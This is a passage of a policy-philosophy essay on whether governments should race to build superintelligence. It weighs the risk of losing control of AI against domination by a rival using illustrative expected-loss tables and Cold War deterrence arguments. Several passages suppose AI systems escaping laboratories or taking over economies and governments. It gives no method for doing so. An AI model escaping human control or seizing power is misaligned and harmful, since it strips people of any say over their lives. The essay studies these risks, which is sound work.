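Suppose racing would cut the chance of domination from 25 to 5 per cent. The table shows how much extra risk of losing control would be worth accepting in return.

| How bad domination is | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| As bad as losing control | 20 points |
| 0.3 times as bad | 6 points |
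| 0.05 times as bad | 1 point |

Two governments could agree about every probability, including that racing would add 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control, and still choose differently. One that thought domination 0.3 times as bad as losing control would race, while one that thought it 0.05 times as bad would hold back.

The calculation should also include the risk of war. Suppose racing made a nuclear war 5 percentage points more likely, and that humanity could recover from such a war, which would be a tenth as bad as losing control of AI. The added risk of war would then use up half a point of the acceptable risk, which is a small share if the acceptable risk is 20 points but half of it if it is only 1 point. But if weakness would invite an attack, holding back could make war more likely than racing would.

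### If the rival goes ahead alone

An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in California. If China would race carelessly even if the United States held back, holding back would remove only part of the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that most of a race's dangers exist even when only the adversary is racing. When deciding whether to race, a government should therefore count only the risk that its own racing would add.

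The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. Losing control counts as a loss of 100, and China always races if America does.

| What happens | Chance of losing control | Chance of Chinese domination | Expected loss if *D* = *E* | Expected loss if *D* = 0.3*E* | Expected loss if *D* = 0.05*E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30% | 5% | 35 | 31.5 | 30.25 |
| Only China races | 25% | 25% | 50 | 32.5 | 26.25 |
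| Neither races | 5% | 5% | 10 | 6.5 | 5.25 |

If domination is as bad as losing control, America should hold back only when it thinks the chance that China would race alone is below about 63 per cent. If domination is 0.3 times as bad, that limit rises to 96 per cent, because the world is much safer when nobody races. If it is 0.05 times as bad, America should hold back even when China is certain to race.

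The baseline also matters to people who are very pessimistic about alignment. If China were going ahead anyway, someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly escape control, whoever built it, should expect an American race mainly to bring the disaster forward, without adding much risk. The pessimist's case against racing depends on the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that somebody delays it long enough to make it safe. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will also see little extra risk in racing, and will worry more about who wins. Racing adds the most danger if alignment is hard but extra time would help solve it.

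### What extinction would destroy

Bostrom and Ord argue that extinction differs in kind from disasters that humanity can recover from. Both build on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the first war is the bigger one. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much bigger, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, 100 trillion people would live over the next million years, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today.

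The loss from extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so the catastrophe is dying out too early. If something else would have killed everyone in 300 years, extinction through AI would mean the loss of far fewer than 100 trillion lives.

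A common objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, governments have a reason to spare future people from tyranny, but no reason to ensure that there are any. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) answers this objection with another of Parfit's ideas. If the Soviet Union had conquered the world, different couples would have met and had children at different times. Eventually, everyone alive would have been someone who would never have been born without the conquest. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't complain that the conquest had made them worse off.

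Someone who counts only harm to particular people therefore has little reason to protect distant generations from tyranny or from extinction. Anyone who thinks tyranny in 500 years would be bad has to judge it in a more impersonal way, and on most such views a world with no people is worse than one where people live decent lives without political freedom. This is a strong reply to the objection. McMahan's further claim, that there is a moral reason to create happy people because life benefits them, is more controversial. It may imply that a vast population with barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller, flourishing one, and he only sketches a way to avoid that conclusion.

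Even someone who ignores future generations should think extinction much worse than most conquests, because it would kill eight billion people. But losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily cause extinction. AI systems might take over the economy and government but leave people alive, with no say in how they were governed. If half of AI takeovers killed everyone and the other half were a tenth as bad, *E* would be 55 per cent as bad as extinction.

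### Whether tyranny could last forever

McMahan thought Soviet domination would be far less bad than extinction, partly because it "could not be expected to last forever". If domination by a rival could last forever, it would be an existential catastrophe too, and *D* might be close to *E*.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past totalitarian regimes. The worst regimes of the twentieth century softened partly because their founders died and less fanatical successors took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Their subjects and officials could also see that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might help it choose loyal successors or keep one ruler alive for centuries. Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government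 arising in the next thousand years, and lasting at least a thousand more, at 5 per cent. He thought it would be 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall.

These are one economist's guesses, but his reasons apply even more strongly to superintelligence. A ruler's AI systems would not grow old or lose faith, and they could go on enforcing the founder's wishes after the founder died. They could also replace the soldiers and officials who have sometimes refused to obey. Permanent rule is much less certain, because members of the ruling group might quarrel over who controlled the AI, and nobody can know that a regime would never choose to change.

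*D* is therefore an average over very different futures, and most of the disagreement about it is over how likely a rival's domination is to be permanent. Suppose that permanent tyranny and losing control would both be as bad as extinction, while temporary domination would be 0.05 times as bad. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a rival's domination would be permanent, *D* would be about 0.15 times *E*, and racing could add just under 3 points of risk before the harm outweighed its 20-point benefit. If the chance were 50 per cent, it could add more than 10.

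People also disagree about whether permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. It could be worse if the regime tortured its enemies for centuries, but people who were powerless yet kept healthy and entertained might still have lives worth living. So a government that feared Chinese domination would have to say what it expected Chinese rule to be like. Mateusz, who analyzed the AI race at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that wanting to lead the world in AI "is not the same as seeking complete world domination".

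Mateusz also separates the claim that American dominance would be good from the claim that racing for it is America's best choice. Even the first claim is doubtful. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would allow lasting totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on it could also empower a dictator at home.

The benefit of racing depends on how likely each side's victory is to end in lasting tyranny. Suppose racing moves 20 points of probability from a Chinese victory to an American one. If a Chinese victory had an 80 per cent chance of ending in lasting tyranny and an American one had a 20 per cent chance, racing would cut the risk of lasting tyranny by 12 points. If the American chance were 50 per cent, it would cut the risk by only 6. Racing helps in both cases, and courts, elections and a free press plausibly make tyranny less likely. But the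 benefit depends on the winner keeping those institutions strong, and a government that weakened them in order to win would lose part of it.

### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, people who said "better dead than Red" meant they would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

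McMahan gives several reasons to reject the slogan. It may express a brave personal preference, but a nuclear war would also kill people who would have chosen to live under Soviet rule. Those who preferred death could still have chosen it after a Soviet victory, so even someone who cares most about freedom should prefer the outcome that leaves more people a choice. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably not have been free either, because any government that emerged from the ruins would have been authoritarian.

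These are good arguments about the Soviet Union, but they apply less well to a superintelligent police state, which might be able to stop its subjects from escaping, rebelling or even dying. They still show that people who say "better dead than Red" are choosing for everyone else, which is the slogan's main weakness as a guide to AI policy.

America couldn't simply choose between war and Soviet rule, so McMahan compared how likely each was under different policies. He argued that America would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to keep its existing policy, provided that disarming didn't raise the chance of Soviet domination by much more than it lowered the chance of nuclear war. He didn't conclude that disarming was the best policy. A much smaller arsenal, kept only to deter a nuclear attack, might have been better than either. Likewise, comparing racing with holding back can't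 rule out a third policy that is better than both.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey made a similar case by counting casualties. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) recalls his earlier estimate that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed America. Deterrence would therefore save lives only if it made war more than 15 times less likely than such an attack. If a disarmed America faced a 30 per cent chance of attack, for example, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 per cent, which Lackey didn't believe it could do.

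The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but this doesn't prove Lackey wrong, since a policy with a 20 per cent chance of disaster avoids it four times out of five. He was right to weigh how likely each disaster is against how bad it is, but he measured badness mainly in deaths. If a rival's rise to power killed 80 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War, extinction would kill 100 times as many. Counting only deaths, a race that cut the chance of domination by 20 percentage points would be justified only if it raised the chance of extinction by no more than a fifth of a point. But this count leaves out the freedom of the survivors and their descendants, which is what most people who fear domination care about.

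The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence with what he called the disaster avoidance principle. Under this principle, people who can rank the possible disasters by how bad and how likely they are, but can't put reliable numbers on them, should choose the policy least likely to lead to any disaster. He thought this favoured deterrence, because nuclear war under deterrence seemed less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament.

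McMahan replied that this ranking isn't enough. Each policy carries some risk of both disasters, as in this example:

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

War under deterrence (10 per cent) is less likely than domination after disarmament (12 per cent), as Kavka supposed. Yet disarmament has less chance of disaster, and no one could have known that from Kavka's ranking alone.

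The principle also treats a small disaster like a large one. If one AI policy carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction and another carried an 11 per cent chance of domination by a rival, which would be a twentieth as bad, Kavka's principle would favour the first policy, although its expected loss is about 18 times as great. Kavka could answer that nobody has a reliable figure for how bad domination would be compared with extinction. That is a fair reply to someone who can't say how much worse extinction would be, but not to someone who is sure it would be many times worse.

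### Threatening harm and risking it

The moral debate about deterrence was also about intentions. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1978), Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A country might be able to prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate against enemy cities if attacked, even though killing the people in them afterwards would be wrong.

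This defence doesn't cover a race to superintelligence. If deterrence works, nobody uses the weapons, but the winner of a race has built the dangerous system and must control it from then on, whether or not the rival ever does anything wrong.

In another respect, racing is easier to defend than deterrence. Kavka discusses an argument by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who imagined a device that bounced enemy missiles back to their launch sites. Dworkin thought a country could justifiably use it even if civilians lived nearby, but could not use a device that aimed the missiles at cities, because that would deter the enemy by putting civilians in danger. A country that races to superintelligence endangers bystanders as a side effect, not as a means to anything, though there are far more of them.

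The size of the risk matters whatever we conclude about intentions. Lackey thought that a nuclear power had to be "nearly certain" its threats would work, given what it was threatening to do. Kavka replied that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible a crime the threat prevents. By the same reasoning, preventing permanent tyranny would justify more risk than preventing the loss of some export markets. How much risk is acceptable would still depend on how likely the tyranny was and how much racing would reduce that likelihood.

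America's Catholic bishops took a more restrictive view in 1983. They accepted nuclear deterrence only to prevent nuclear war, and only as a step towards disarmament. Kavka objected that this was inconsistent, because they seemed to approve of the threat while condemning both carrying it out and any intention to do wrong. But their conditions make sense even without their theory of intentions. Under the same conditions, a country could compete in AI to avoid domination while it worked for an agreement, but not to dominate others.

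### The benefits of superintelligence

The comparison so far has left out the many lives that superintelligence could save. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the analogy with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

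In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it would kill everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33 per cent.

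The 97 per cent figure is the point at which the average existing person's life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. The calculation leaves out future generations. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

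In Bostrom's more detailed models, the developer can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. If it is higher, it is best to wait, but seldom for ten years or more unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

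That plan works only if the developer can pause at the most valuable moment, which is difficult in a close race. Bostrom's reasoning is therefore a better argument for building superintelligence at some point than for racing to it. A cancer cure discovered by a Chinese company would also work in America if China shared it.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. If a superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, getting it three years sooner by racing would save up to 2.3 per cent of the people now alive. If we count only existing people and treat every death as equally bad, that would justify at most about 2.3 percentage points of extra extinction risk. On the same assumptions, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations makes the case for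 waiting much stronger, because a few years' delay would harm them very little.

Superintelligence might also protect future generations from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and he expects the risk from other technologies to grow. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, or about a third of a percentage point per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Even if superintelligence would have removed that risk completely, a ten-year delay would be worth it if it made losing control half a percentage point less likely. If the risk from pandemics were ten times greater than Ord estimates, the delay would have to make losing control more than 3 percentage points less likely.

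### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

These calculations need probabilities, and experts disagree widely about them. Stefánsson writes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on whether people have numerical probabilities, can only rank outcomes by likelihood, or can't do even that. For superintelligence, people can confidently make some comparisons, such as that two rivals racing without tests are more dangerous than one developer who is free to stop, but their numerical estimates are much less reliable.

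Treating a disputed risk as zero would be a mistake. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable; viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

Another approach is to avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* connects the precautionary principle with a tradition in decision theory whose maxim is "Live to fight another day". If China might race alone, extinction is possible whatever America does, so comparing only the worst outcomes doesn't settle whether America should race, even though the maxim seems to count against it. This approach also gives a one in a million chance of extinction as much weight as a one in three chance, so it would forbid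 almost everything.

A government can instead test its decision against the full range of reasonable estimates. Suppose experts agree only that racing would lower the chance of domination by between 5 and 20 percentage points, that it would raise the chance of losing control by between 2 and 15 points, and that domination is between 0.05 and 1 times as bad as losing control. Measured in equivalent points of risk of losing control, the net effect of racing then ranges from a reduction of 18 points to an increase of nearly 15. Anyone who is sure of the answer must be sure of much narrower ranges, and should be able to justify them.

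When the answer flips like this, it makes sense for a government to prefer choices it can reverse and learn from. A country with a six-month lead could wait two months for test results and still be ahead, but it couldn't take back a superintelligence that had escaped. Waiting can also be irreversible if a rival is weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage, so the case for waiting depends on good intelligence about the rival. Better security and alignment research are worthwhile throughout the range, because they reduce one danger without adding much to the other.

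### Who may take the risk

A soldier may choose to risk death for their country. McMahan points out that even if every citizen were willing to do the same, that wouldn't mean they were willing to risk everyone dying at once. People who risk their own lives usually expect others to survive and benefit.

Many of the people at risk would not be citizens of the countries taking the risk. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the five nuclear powers held a third of the world's population, so the other two-thirds faced the danger of a nuclear winter without having any nuclear weapons. America and China together hold about a fifth of the world's people today. Lackey draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing a risk is fair when the people exposed to it impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do to one another. Kenya has no frontier AI companies, so Kenyans can't put Americans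 at comparable risk. Kenyans might gain from American medicines, but nobody has asked them whether that benefit is worth the risk.

Still, a rule that nobody may impose a serious risk without everyone's consent would forbid every option. If America held back and China came to dominate the world, Taiwan would suffer from a decision its people had not made. Sick people whom superintelligence could have cured might likewise say they never consented to a pause. People can reasonably demand that the choice be public, that those who make it answer to voters, and that other countries have some say before anyone takes an irreversible step. An elected government has a much stronger claim to make this choice than a company's chief executive, but it weakens that claim if it races in secret.

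It also matters who judges how bad the outcomes are. *Democratising Risk* criticises definitions of existential risk that depend on lost value for tying the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. *D* and *E* have the same problem. A general may rate defeat far worse than a farmer would, and a researcher who hopes for trillions of future lives may rate extinction far worse than either of them would. Governments can't avoid making such judgements, but they can publish them and let people object.

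Leaders may also be tempted to take risks that are good only for themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. In Bostrom's simple model, a leader with eight years left to live who cared only about living longer would launch superintelligence at any risk below 99.4 per cent. Voters could remove such a leader, but future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, can't vote. A majority of everyone now alive might therefore approve a gamble that was good for them and terrible for their descendants.
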